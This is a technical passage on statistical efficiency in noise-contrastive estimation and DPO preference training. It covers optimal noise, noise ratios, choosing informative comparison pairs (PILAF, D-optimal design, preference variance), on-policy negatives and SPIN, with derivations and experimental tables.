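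Without the restriction to Gaussians, the best noise distribution looks unlike the data distribution. For estimating the mean of a standard Gaussian, its density is proportional to $|x|e^{-x^2/2}$, which has two peaks and is zero at the centre. Chehab and colleagues tested this kind of noise for estimating a mean, a variance and a correlation. It did better than noise with the same distribution as the data at all noise proportions, including those far from the limit in which they derived it.

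Better noise can reduce the error only so far, however. Noise with the same distribution as the data already comes within a factor of $1+1/\nu$ of the bound, so better noise can at most halve the error at $\nu=1$ and cut it by about a tenth at $\nu=10$. When noise samples greatly outnumber data samples, the error with optimal noise is about $1+0.64/\nu$ times the bound for a Gaussian mean and $1+0.47/\nu$ times the bound for a variance. Badly chosen noise can increase the error without limit, particularly when it lies far from the data.

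The optimal noise is also impractical because its formula contains the data density and the score at the true parameters, which the user is trying to find. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2023), in *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning*, conclude that the optimal noise may be harder to sample from than the data distribution and that the gain from using it may be modest. Noise that imitates the data is a reasonable choice for a user who doesn't know the data density or the score.

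That longer paper also extends the theory to unnormalized models. If only the density's normalizing constant $Z$ is unknown, noise equal to the data is exactly optimal. The known function divided by the noise density then equals $Z$ at every point, so random sampling adds no error. If other parameters are unknown too, the best noise is a compromise. The score for the log of the constant is $-1$ everywhere, which gives every point some importance. For the mean of a standard Gaussian, the factor multiplying the data density changes from $|x|$ to $\sqrt{1+x^2}$, so the optimal noise density is no longer zero at the centre.

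### How much noise to use

The best noise-to-data ratio $\nu$ depends on which resource is limited. If data are limited and noise samples are unlimited, more noise always reduces the error. When the noise distribution equals the data distribution, raising $\nu$ from 1 to 10 lowers the error from 2 to 1.1 times the Cramér-Rao bound.

If computing time is limited and data are abundant, the total number of samples $T$ is fixed, so each extra noise sample replaces a data sample. When the noise distribution matches the data distribution, the error is proportional to $(1+\nu)^2/\nu$. Chehab and colleagues prove that an even split, $\nu=1$, is best in this case; using $\nu=10$ would triple the error. In their Gaussian experiments with other noise distributions, the best share of noise was usually below one half.

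In the opposite limit, where almost all samples are data, Chehab and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that the few noise samples should all fall on points with the same score, where the data density times the squared score is largest. When estimating a Gaussian's mean, they would all fall on a single point $\sqrt2$ standard deviations to one side of the mean. When estimating its variance, they would fall $\sqrt5$ standard deviations from the mean, on either side or both. The argument uses three heuristic approximations, and such noise violates the usual requirement that the noise density be nonzero wherever the data density is.

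The coin example shows how this could still work. Suppose the noise always lands tails. The number of tails in the noise is then fixed, and the classifier recovers the share of tails in the data, which is the maximum likelihood estimate. The error equals the Cramér-Rao bound for any $\nu$. But this works only because the model is normalized, so the probability of heads is one minus the probability of tails. If the normalizing constant were a free parameter, all-tails noise would give no information about heads. A fair coin would then be the best noise for estimating the share of heads at every $\nu$, with an error of 1.64 times the bound at $\nu=1$.

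### Estimated noise and other losses

NCE assumes that the user knows the noise density, but estimating it can be better. *Analysis of Noise Contrastive Estimation from the Perspective of Asymptotic Variance* (Uehara, Matsuda and Komaki, 2018) proves that fitting the noise distribution's parameters to the noise sample and using the fitted values in the classifier gives an asymptotic variance no higher than using the true values.

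Suppose 1,000 data flips give 800 heads and 1,000 flips of a fair noise coin give 520. With a free normalizing constant, NCE estimates the probability of heads as $800/520$ times the noise probability. If we use the true noise probability of 0.5, the estimate is 0.77. If we instead use the observed noise share of 0.52, the chance excess of heads in the noise sample cancels, and the estimate is 0.80, the share in the data. In general the cancellation is only partial, but Uehara and colleagues show that it is complete for the parameters of interest, giving the variance of maximum likelihood, if the noise model matches the data model around the true values.

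Uehara and colleagues also compare loss functions. With known noise, the logistic loss has the lowest asymptotic variance in a broad class that includes the Bregman losses, whatever the noise distribution. With estimated noise, a loss based on the KL divergence can do better, but the proof that it is optimal requires a noise model that matches the data model. For practical use, they recommend estimating the noise and keeping the logistic loss.

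*Unified estimation framework for unnormalized models with statistical efficiency* (2019) develops estimators that reach the efficiency of maximum likelihood without computing the normalizing constant. As Chehab and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper, one such approach reuses the data sample as the noise sample and estimates the noise density from it, so the two samples share the same random fluctuations. This approach relies on the strong assumption that the error in the estimated density shrinks faster than the error in the parameters.

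Monte Carlo maximum likelihood (MC-MLE) instead uses noise samples to estimate the normalizing constant, then maximizes the resulting approximate likelihood. *Noise contrastive estimation: asymptotics, comparison with MC-MLE* (Riou-Durand and Chopin, 2018) proves that NCE never has a higher asymptotic variance than MC-MLE if the noise samples are independent and the noise-to-data ratio $\nu$ stays fixed as both samples grow. When the noise distribution equals the data distribution, both methods have $(1+1/\nu)$ times the asymptotic variance of maximum likelihood. They also become equivalent if the dataset is fixed and only the noise sample grows.

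NCE has an advantage over Monte Carlo maximum likelihood because it limits the weight of noise samples at points where the model density is much higher than the noise density. Monte Carlo maximum likelihood weights each noise sample by the ratio of the two densities, so one unlikely sample can dominate the estimate. NCE uses a classifier probability as the weight, which cannot exceed one. Riou-Durand and Chopin tested both methods on 1,000 observations from a three-dimensional truncated Gaussian, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. NCE's advantage was largest when there were few noise samples or the noise had an unsuitable width.

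Pihlaja and colleagues had found the same weakness in a closely related importance-sampling loss. They fitted a four-dimensional model to data with heavier tails than the Gaussian noise. The importance-sampling loss had infinite asymptotic error but gave acceptable results in finite samples, and the logistic loss did best.

### What carries over to source-labelled pairs

Changing the negatives in source-labelled pairs usually changes the policy that DPO learns, so a lower variance could mean a more precise estimate of the wrong policy. A fair comparison needs a fixed target, which the developer can get with $\beta=1$ by always matching the reference policy to the negatives.

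Suppose the target is fixed, the policy can represent it and the pairs are independent. Treating the order of each pair as the label makes the DPO loss an ordinary logistic likelihood. For $N$ pairs, the asymptotic covariance of the parameters is therefore $J^{-1}/N$, where

$$J=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}\big],$$

Here $d$ is the margin at the optimum and $\Delta$ is its gradient with respect to the parameters. A pair is informative if the classifier gives the two responses similar probabilities of being the chosen one and the two responses would move the parameters differently. This is the main idea of the optimal-noise theorem, except that a noise sample in NCE is useful if its own score is large, while a pair is useful if the difference between its two scores is large. A rejected response that affects the parameters in the same way as the chosen response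 therefore contributes nothing.

If the negatives have the same distribution as the chosen responses, every pair has a margin of zero at the optimum and $J$ is half the Fisher information, so the error is twice the Cramér-Rao bound, as in binary NCE at $\nu=1$. With $K$ such negatives per chosen response, the error under the ranking loss is $1+1/K$ times the bound, which is consistent with the large-$K$ limit that Ma and Collins prove. But in this set-up the reference policy would already equal the distribution the developer wants to learn, so training could achieve nothing.

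The exact form of the best noise does not carry over. For the coin, with heads and tails as two responses and one negative per pair, the errors are:

| Probability of heads under the negatives | Error relative to the Cramér-Rao bound |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (same as the chosen responses) | 2.00 |
| 0.67 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 4.25 |

The fair coin no longer has an advantage, and negatives that are mostly tails, which did well in binary NCE at $\nu=1$, do badly. A pair of identical outcomes adds no information here, and without some pairs in which tails is chosen over heads, the margin grows without limit. This happens when the negatives are always tails. A developer should therefore not copy the optimal noise for binary NCE into a preference dataset.

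The result on noise proportion suggests using several negatives per chosen response when negatives cost much less than chosen responses. Suppose a chosen response costs $c_w$, a negative costs $c_l$, and each chosen response is paired with $K$ negatives. When the noise distribution matches the data distribution, the error for a fixed budget is proportional to $(1+1/K)(c_w+Kc_l)$, which is smallest at $K=\sqrt{c_w/c_l}$. The best $K$ is therefore 1 if the costs are equal and 5 if a chosen response costs 25 times as much as a negative. These costs must include training, because training on a long negative can cost as much as training on a chosen response, even if a small model wrote the negative.

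The advantage of the logistic loss applies more directly to DPO. When the policy can fit the pairs exactly, minimizing DPO's loss is maximum likelihood estimation on their labels, so no other loss in the BPO family can give a lower asymptotic variance.

All of these results assume that the model is correctly specified. If it isn't, the noise distribution also affects the value the estimate converges to, so the noise with the lowest variance may lead to a worse estimate. The original NCE theorems also assume that the user chose the noise without looking at the data, but developers often select rejected responses based on the chosen responses they will be paired with.

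The large-sample assumption is the hardest to satisfy. When the noise distribution equals the data distribution, the theory gives an expected KL divergence between the true and fitted distributions of $(1+1/\nu)$ times the number of parameters, divided by twice the number of data samples. For a model with 8 billion free parameters and 200,000 pairs ($\nu = 1$), that would be 40,000, which is implausibly large even for long responses. The formula holds only when there are many more samples than parameters, while preference optimization starts from a trained model and changes it in relatively few directions. The theory can suggest which pairs are informative, but its error factors don't predict how many pairs a language model will need.

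## Which judged pairs carry the most information

If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can express the true reward, DPO converges to the same policy for any set of judged pairs that connects the responses. A developer can then choose pairs based only on how much information their labels provide. Without those conditions, choosing pairs for efficiency also changes the policy that DPO converges to.

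### The information in one comparison

Suppose a judge compares responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt and prefers $a$ with probability $p=\sigma(r_\theta(a)-r_\theta(b))$. Let $g=\nabla_\theta r_\theta(a)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(b)$ be the difference between the two reward gradients. The derivative of the label's log-likelihood is $(1-p)\,g$ if $a$ wins and $-p\,g$ if $b$ wins. Its average is zero, and its average outer product with itself is the Fisher information of the comparison:

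$$p(1-p)^2\,gg^{\top}+(1-p)\,p^2\,gg^{\top}=p(1-p)\,gg^{\top}.$$

In DPO the reward is the implicit reward, so $g=\beta\,(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(b))$. Information adds across independent comparisons, and its average per pair is the matrix $J$ introduced for source-labelled pairs.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result for any distribution of pairs. A pair is informative when its label is uncertain and its two responses have very different gradients, but these conditions often conflict. Responses of nearly equal quality make the label uncertain, but they are often similar, so their gradients almost cancel. Very different responses often differ so much in quality that the label is predictable. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals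 little about either player's ability.

A judge can also pick the best of $K$ responses. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) derives the information in that choice for a reward that is linear in the responses' features. The information is the covariance of the features, with each response weighted by its probability of being chosen, and $K=2$ gives the formula above. If four responses are equally good and each has its own reward parameter, one choice among all four gives as much information as 1.5 comparisons of random pairs.

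### How large the reward gap should be

Suppose the reward is $\theta\varphi(y)$, where $\varphi$ is a known feature and $\theta$ is the only unknown. If the reward gap between two responses is $x$, the information about $\theta$ is proportional to $x^2p(1-p)$. The table shows how the information changes with the gap.

| Reward gap $x$ | Better response wins | $x^2p(1-p)$ | Comparisons needed, relative to $x=2.4$ |
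|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 2.2 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.283 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.021 | 20 |

The peak is near $x=2.4$, where the better response wins about 92 per cent of the time. If $\theta$ were 10 per cent larger, the win rate would rise by 1.7 percentage points at a gap of 2.4, by 1.2 points at 0.5 and by only 0.02 points at 8. The labels are also much noisier at 0.5 than at 2.4, so the change there is harder to detect.

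When the reward has several parameters, a tie can be informative. Suppose people value correctness and brevity, and one response is more correct while the other is shorter by just enough to make up for it. The label is then as uncertain as possible even though the responses are very different, so it gives a lot of information about how people trade correctness against brevity. However, it gives no information about the overall strength of their preferences, because doubling both weights would leave the tie unchanged. For a linear reward with parameter vector $\theta$, the information in the direction of $\theta$ is again proportional to $x^2p(1-p)$, which is zero for a tie. DPO needs to estimate this strength because it determines how far the policy should move from the reference policy.

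Each comparison gives information about only one direction in parameter space, so the pairs also need to differ from one another. Shen and colleagues use D-optimality, a classical criterion, to choose the set of pairs whose total information matrix has the largest determinant. They applied it to the last layer of a reward model and compared it with other strategies, including choosing near-ties and choosing the largest predicted gaps. Responses came from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and an existing reward model acted as the judge. D-optimal selection gave more accurate and more stable reward models than the alternatives.

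Shen and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts usually made learning more efficient. Standard DPO cannot use such comparisons, because the $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel only when both responses answer the same prompt. Their experiments evaluated reward models rather than policies trained on the selected pairs.

### PILAF's sampler

As with the optimal noise in NCE, the most informative pairs depend on parameters that the developer doesn't yet know. PILAF uses the current model's implicit rewards as a substitute. Its theoretical version, T-PILAF, defines two variants of the current policy:

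$$\pi^+\propto\pi_\theta\,e^{\hat r_\theta}\propto\pi_\theta^{1+\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta},\qquad \pi^-\propto\pi_\theta\,e^{-\hat r_\theta}\propto\pi_\theta^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}.$$

The policy $\pi^+$ moves further in the direction training has already taken, while $\pi^-$ moves part of the way back toward the reference policy. Let $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ be the averages of $e^{\hat r_\theta}$ and $e^{-\hat r_\theta}$ over responses from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. T-PILAF draws one response each from $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ with probability $Z^+Z^-/(1+Z^+Z^-)$, and otherwise draws both from $\pi_\theta$. A judge then labels the pair, so a response from $\pi^-$ can still be the chosen response.

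If $d$ is the current margin between two responses, T-PILAF samples the pair with a frequency proportional to

$$\pi_\theta(a)\,\pi_\theta(b)\,\big(2+e^{d}+e^{-d}\big)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a)\,\pi_\theta(b)}{\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)}.$$

Compared with plain on-policy sampling, this favours pairs with a margin of 2 over tied pairs by a factor of 2.4, and pairs with a margin of 4 by a factor of 14. The reason is that DPO weights a reward error by how much it changes the predicted win rate. If the current margin is 4 and the true reward gap is 3, the predicted win rate is wrong by only 3 percentage points, so DPO makes a small correction. If the margin is 0 and the true gap is −1, the win rate is wrong by 23 points and the correction is about eight times as large. The reward error is 1 in both cases, and the KL-penalized objective weights both errors equally when the current policy is equally likely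 to produce the two pairs.

T-PILAF compensates by sampling high-margin pairs more often. Feng and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient then points in the direction that improves the KL-penalized objective, apart from a remainder that depends on the squared errors in the reward gaps. In the example, the two pairs have nearly equal influence when the errors are 0.1. When the errors are 1, the high-margin pair has 1.8 times as much influence, so T-PILAF overcorrects. The bound on the remainder also grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

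Their variance theorem assumes that the policy can express the true reward. The same reweighting cancels the $p(1-p)$ factor in the information, up to a constant, and makes the parameter estimates most precise in the directions that matter most for the objective. The policy's shortfall is then at most proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of comparisons. But the last step of the proof replaces responses from the current policy with responses from the optimal one, which is exact only if the two are the same. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't rule out a better sampler.

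### PILAF in practice

Sampling exactly from $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ is impractical with a language model, so Feng and colleagues approximate them one token at a time. For $\pi^+$, they multiply the current model's logits by $1+\beta$ and subtract $\beta$ times the reference model's logits. For $\pi^-$, they multiply the current model's logits by $1-\beta$ and add $\beta$ times the reference model's logits. The approximation adjusts each token without accounting for how that token affects the rest of the response.

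The practical method also sets $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ to 1, so each pair has an even chance of coming from the two variants. In T-PILAF, that probability is never below one half, and it rises as the implicit rewards spread out. It would be 73 per cent if those rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The practical method therefore uses fewer of these contrasting pairs than T-PILAF. On average, generating a pair takes 1.5 times as many model passes as plain on-policy sampling, but it needs the same number of labels.

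The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, with $\beta=0.1$. A separate reward model simulated the judge and also scored the results. In iterative DPO, the model writes a large batch of responses before each round of training. The comparison covers the second round. In online DPO, the model writes new responses at every step. The table reports the KL-penalized objective.

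| Sampling method | Iterative: reward | KL | Objective | Online: reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain on-policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Current model against reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

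PILAF had the best objective in both settings. In iterative DPO, it matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40 per cent less training. The online objective reported for the method that pairs the current model with the reference differs from the −8.07 calculated from its reward and KL divergence, but that method still ranks last.

Most of PILAF's advantage over plain on-policy sampling came from staying closer to the reference policy. The lower KL divergence accounts for 1.02 of the 1.38-point gain in iterative DPO and 0.61 of the 0.69-point gain in online DPO. A larger $\beta$ would also reduce the divergence but would usually reduce the reward, whereas PILAF slightly increased the reward. In online DPO, choosing the best and worst of eight responses gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence during training, although PILAF ended with a better objective value.

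### Fewer gradient steps

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, had already used nearly the same weighting to make DPO converge in fewer steps. They studied a policy with one logit per response and rewards between 0 and 1, and assumed exact gradients. With uniformly sampled pairs, the error in any reward gap after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. Mixing uniform pairs with pairs that contrast high and low implicit rewards lowers the bound to $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five steps, the first bound is 0.07 and the second is about 0.0000002.

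Near the solution, an ordinary gradient step corrects different pairs' errors by different fractions. Sampling each pair in inverse proportion to $\sigma(d)\sigma(-d)$ evens out these fractions, so a suitable learning rate can remove nearly all the error in one step. This result is about optimization rather than labels, because an exact gradient already includes every pair's true win rate. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove only that the mixed sampler quickly reduces the error to roughly the noise level, and they give no matching lower bound for uniform sampling.

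Their practical method draws half-contrasting pairs from $\pi_\theta^{3/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}$ and $\pi_\theta^{1/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}$, so at $\beta=0.1$ it moves five times as far from the current policy as PILAF does. A reward model labelled the pairs and measured win rates against the starting model. On prompts from the Safe-RLHF dataset, the win rate after three rounds was 80.7 per cent, compared with 78.3 for plain on-policy sampling and 73.3 when both responses came from the reference policy. On a second set of prompts, the win rates were 84.4, 83.5 and 79.0, in the same order. On that second set, the lead over on-policy sampling was smaller than the variation between runs, so most of the gain over reference-policy sampling came from using the current model.

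### Choosing prompts by preference variance

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) select prompts instead of pairs. They sample several responses to a prompt, calculate the win probability $p$ for every pair, and call the variance of these probabilities the preference variance. It is near zero if all the responses are about equally good, and it can't exceed 0.25.

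Guo and colleagues state that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of its preference variance under the current model's implicit rewards. This cannot be true at the first step of training, when all implicit rewards are zero, because every prompt then has zero preference variance, yet DPO still makes an update. A similar bound holds at that step if the variance is computed from the judge's preference probabilities. The gradient at that step is an average of terms proportional to $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the judge's probability of preferring one response to the other, so its size is at most proportional to the square root of the judge's preference variance. In practice, Guo and colleagues estimate the variance with a separate reward model, which is closer to the judge-based version.

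The rule of choosing prompts with high preference variance appears to contradict the Fisher information formula, but the two quantities matter at different stages of training. Since $p$ averages one half, the preference variance equals $\tfrac14-\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$, so the rule selects the prompts with the most predictable labels. A reward gap of 8 contributes more to preference variance than a gap of 2.4, even though it carries a twentieth of the information in the one-parameter example. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair even odds, so pairs with predictable labels produce the largest average updates. Fisher information describes how precise the estimate is near the end, when the model has already learned the easy comparisons.

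Guo and colleagues compared training on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. For each prompt, they used the response the reward model scored highest as the chosen response and the one it scored lowest as the rejected response. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
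|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback's original pairs. Training on the 10 per cent of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a win rate of 34.3 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for the full dataset. The smaller dataset may have done better because of mistaken labels, an imperfect model or the way training proceeded. Statistical efficiency can't explain the result, because extra comparisons never reduce the Fisher information.

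### Better rewards or a better policy

The best pairs for estimating rewards may not be the best for improving a policy. If the learned rewards contain small errors $e_i$, the resulting policy falls short of the best value of the KL-penalized objective by approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_{i<j}\pi^*(i)\,\pi^*(j)\,(e_i-e_j)^2.$$

An error in the estimated reward gap between two responses matters most when the optimal policy produces both of them often. An error about two terrible responses makes the reward model less accurate but hardly affects the policy.

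In the running example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The next table compares ways of dividing a large number of comparisons among the pairs. The mix that is best for the rewards minimizes the total squared error in the three reward gaps. The on-policy and T-PILAF rows assume the current policy is already optimal and ignore pairs of identical responses. The last two columns show how many more comparisons each mix needs than the mix that is best for the policy.

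| Choice of pairs | Percentages at β = 0.5 (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Extra at β = 0.5 | Extra at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the policy | 22, 59, 19 | none | none |
| Best for the rewards | 36, 36, 28 | 16% | 2% |
| Equal numbers | 33, 33, 33 | 18% | 3% |
| Plain on-policy | 4, 79, 18 | 33% | 5% |
| T-PILAF | 3, 68, 29 | 16% | 7% |

With a smaller $\beta$, the optimal policy rarely produces A, so the best mix of comparisons for the policy shifts toward comparing B with C. At $\beta=0.1$, about 99 per cent should be between B and C. Plain on-policy sampling also concentrates on B and C at $\beta=0.5$, but it includes too few comparisons with A. T-PILAF is more efficient than on-policy sampling at $\beta=0.5$ and slightly less efficient at $\beta=1$.

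*Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (2020) found a similar conflict between earning a high reward and learning the reward function accurately. It simulated a robot that could ask a person only a limited number of questions about which images were interesting. When the questions were chosen to reduce regret, the robot earned at least as much reward as it did under any other rule tested, but it learned a less accurate reward function than when they were chosen for information gain.

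Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs for their effect on the final policy. Unlike PILAF, their method selects from a fixed pool of responses before anyone has labelled a pair. They prove upper and lower bounds on the shortfall of a DPO policy. Both are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),\qquad \Sigma_D=\mathbb{E}_D\big[gg^{\top}\big],$$

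where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $I(\theta^*)$ is the Fisher information of the optimal policy's own responses, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of the average of $gg^{\top}$ over the selected pairs. The criterion favours pairs that provide information in directions where a parameter error would change the policy most. Since the optimal parameters are unknown, the practical version uses the reference policy's parameters, which gives a nearly optimal choice if the two are close.

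The criterion leaves out $p(1-p)$ because the proof assumes bounded rewards and absorbs that factor into the constants. This omission can matter when reward gaps are large. In the one-parameter example, the criterion would score a pair with a gap of 8 eleven times as high as a pair with a gap of 2.4, although the label on the first pair carries only a twentieth as much information.

In simulations with small reward differences and a reference policy that strongly favoured a few responses, the practical method came close to the version that used the true parameters. Sampling pairs according to the reference policy's probabilities did worse than choosing them uniformly. Han and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B on pairs from HH-RLHF, selecting 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 available. Their selections gave higher win rates than arbitrary subsets of the same size at every sampling temperature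 they tested, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

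## Negatives drawn from the current model

Choosing pairs for the information in their labels requires a judge. A developer who already has good responses, written by people or by a stronger model, doesn't need one and can use those as the chosen responses and generate the negatives with the model being trained. These pairs are source-labelled, so the result of training depends on the negatives, which change whenever the model does.

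### A copy of the model as noise

NCE models often underfit when the noise is too simple, because the classifier can tell the noise from data without learning much. Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggested fitting a preliminary model and using that as the noise. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, took this idea to its extreme with self-contrastive estimation, which copies the model after every training step and uses the copy as the noise for the next step.

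With equal numbers of data and noise samples, NCE maximizes

$$V=\mathbb{E}_{p_d}\log\frac{p_m}{p_m+p_n}+\mathbb{E}_{p_n}\log\frac{p_n}{p_m+p_n}.$$

The noise $p_n$ is a frozen copy, so only $p_m$ depends on the parameters. Writing $g=\nabla\log p_m$,

$$\nabla V=\mathbb{E}_{p_d}\Big[\frac{p_n}{p_m+p_n}\,g\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{p_n}\Big[\frac{p_m}{p_m+p_n}\,g\Big].$$

Immediately after copying, both fractions equal one half. The second average is then over the model's own samples, where the score averages to zero because the model's probabilities always add up to one. This leaves $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{p_d}[g]$, which is half the gradient of the log-likelihood. The factor of one half only changes the learning rate.

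Self-contrastive estimation has the same gradient as maximum likelihood, but it switches to a new objective at every step, whereas maximum likelihood maximizes one function throughout training. Each new objective starts at $-2\log2$ because the model cannot be distinguished from its own copy, so the value of the loss does not measure progress.

Gutmann and colleagues describe the same procedure as following noisy gradients of the likelihood. For a normalized model, the negatives contribute nothing to the gradient on average, but they double its variance near the optimum. NCE has the same factor of two when noise and data share a distribution. Language models are normalized, so a developer could drop the negatives and fine-tune on the data alone. If the copy of the model that generates the negatives stays fixed for many steps, NCE is still a valid estimator, but its updates no longer approximate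 the likelihood gradient.

### The same result for DPO

Pan and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO when the chosen responses come from a fixed source $\pi_w$ and the negatives come from the current policy. At the first step every pair has weight one half, and the negatives' gradients average to zero. The expected gradient is therefore exactly $\beta/2$ times that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Later the weights vary, and Pan and colleagues approximate them with $\sigma(z)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$. For small $\beta$ they obtain

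$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\log\pi_\theta]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big),$$

which is supervised fine-tuning with a weak KL penalty.

The approximation leaves out a term as large as the KL penalty. The same expansion produces $\tfrac{\beta^2}{8}\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}\big[(\log\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2\big]$, which also pulls the policy toward the reference, and Pan and colleagues fold it into an error term. For a policy that can represent any probabilities, we can find the limit without approximating. Setting $\pi_l=\pi_\theta$ in the formula for source-labelled pairs and solving for $\pi_\theta$ gives

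$$\pi_\theta\;\propto\;\pi_w^{\,1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

In the running example, the reference policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the chosen source is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). With $\beta=0.1$ the limit is (0.222, 0.307, 0.471). Minimizing the approximate objective would give C a probability of 0.485, so the approximation accounts for only about half of the shift toward the reference.

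With fixed reference negatives, the model's probability of producing C overshoots to more than 99.9 per cent. Refreshing the negatives prevents this at the same $\beta$. Once the model produces C more often than the chosen source does, C becomes more common among the negatives than among the chosen responses, so training lowers its probability.

The linear approximation is accurate only for small margins, and a small $\beta$ doesn't guarantee them. In the PILAF experiments, $\beta$ was 0.1 and the KL divergence reached 35, so the model's own responses had an average implicit reward of 3.5. A pair that the model misorders by 3.5 has a weight of 0.97, while the linear formula gives 1.38.

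Pan and colleagues tested the theorem on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, using the best available response to each prompt as the chosen one. They compared DPO using on-policy negatives with further fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and all figures are averaged over three runs.

| Data and method | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
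|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2, fine-tuning | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2, DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-tuning | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

The two methods scored within one point of each other everywhere except on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback, where DPO led by 1.8 points. DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, so the negatives may have helped slightly, but Pan and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs. The two methods could also have reached similar scores through different updates.

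If the theorem is a good guide, on-policy negatives are a poor choice when fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes the model worse. This happened to the Olmo 3 team, which used negatives from a much smaller model instead.

### SPIN

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) refreshes the negatives once per round. Its method, SPIN, starts from a fine-tuned model and reuses that model's fine-tuning data. In each round, the latest model generates a response to every prompt. These responses are the negatives, and the dataset's responses are the chosen ones. The model then trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. The latest model also replaces the reference policy each round, unlike in Pan and colleagues' set-up.

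If training reaches the minimum in round $t$, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_t\left(\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ stands for the coefficient that Chen, Deng and colleagues call $\lambda$. They prove that a model that already matches the chosen source stays there, and that for any other model some value of $\lambda$ makes training move it. They conclude that the process naturally converges to the chosen source, but the theorem only identifies where it can stop.

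Taking logs shows that each round multiplies the gap between $\log\pi_t$ and $\log\pi_w$ by $1-1/\beta$, apart from a constant for each prompt. With $\beta=1$, the model matches the chosen source after one round. With $\beta=0.5$, the gap changes sign and keeps its size, so the running example alternates forever between (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.05, 0.18, 0.77). With $\beta=0.1$, the gap grows ninefold every round. The rounds converge only if $\beta$ is above one half or training stops well before the minimum. If each round takes only one small step, SPIN follows the likelihood gradient, as self-contrastive estimation does.

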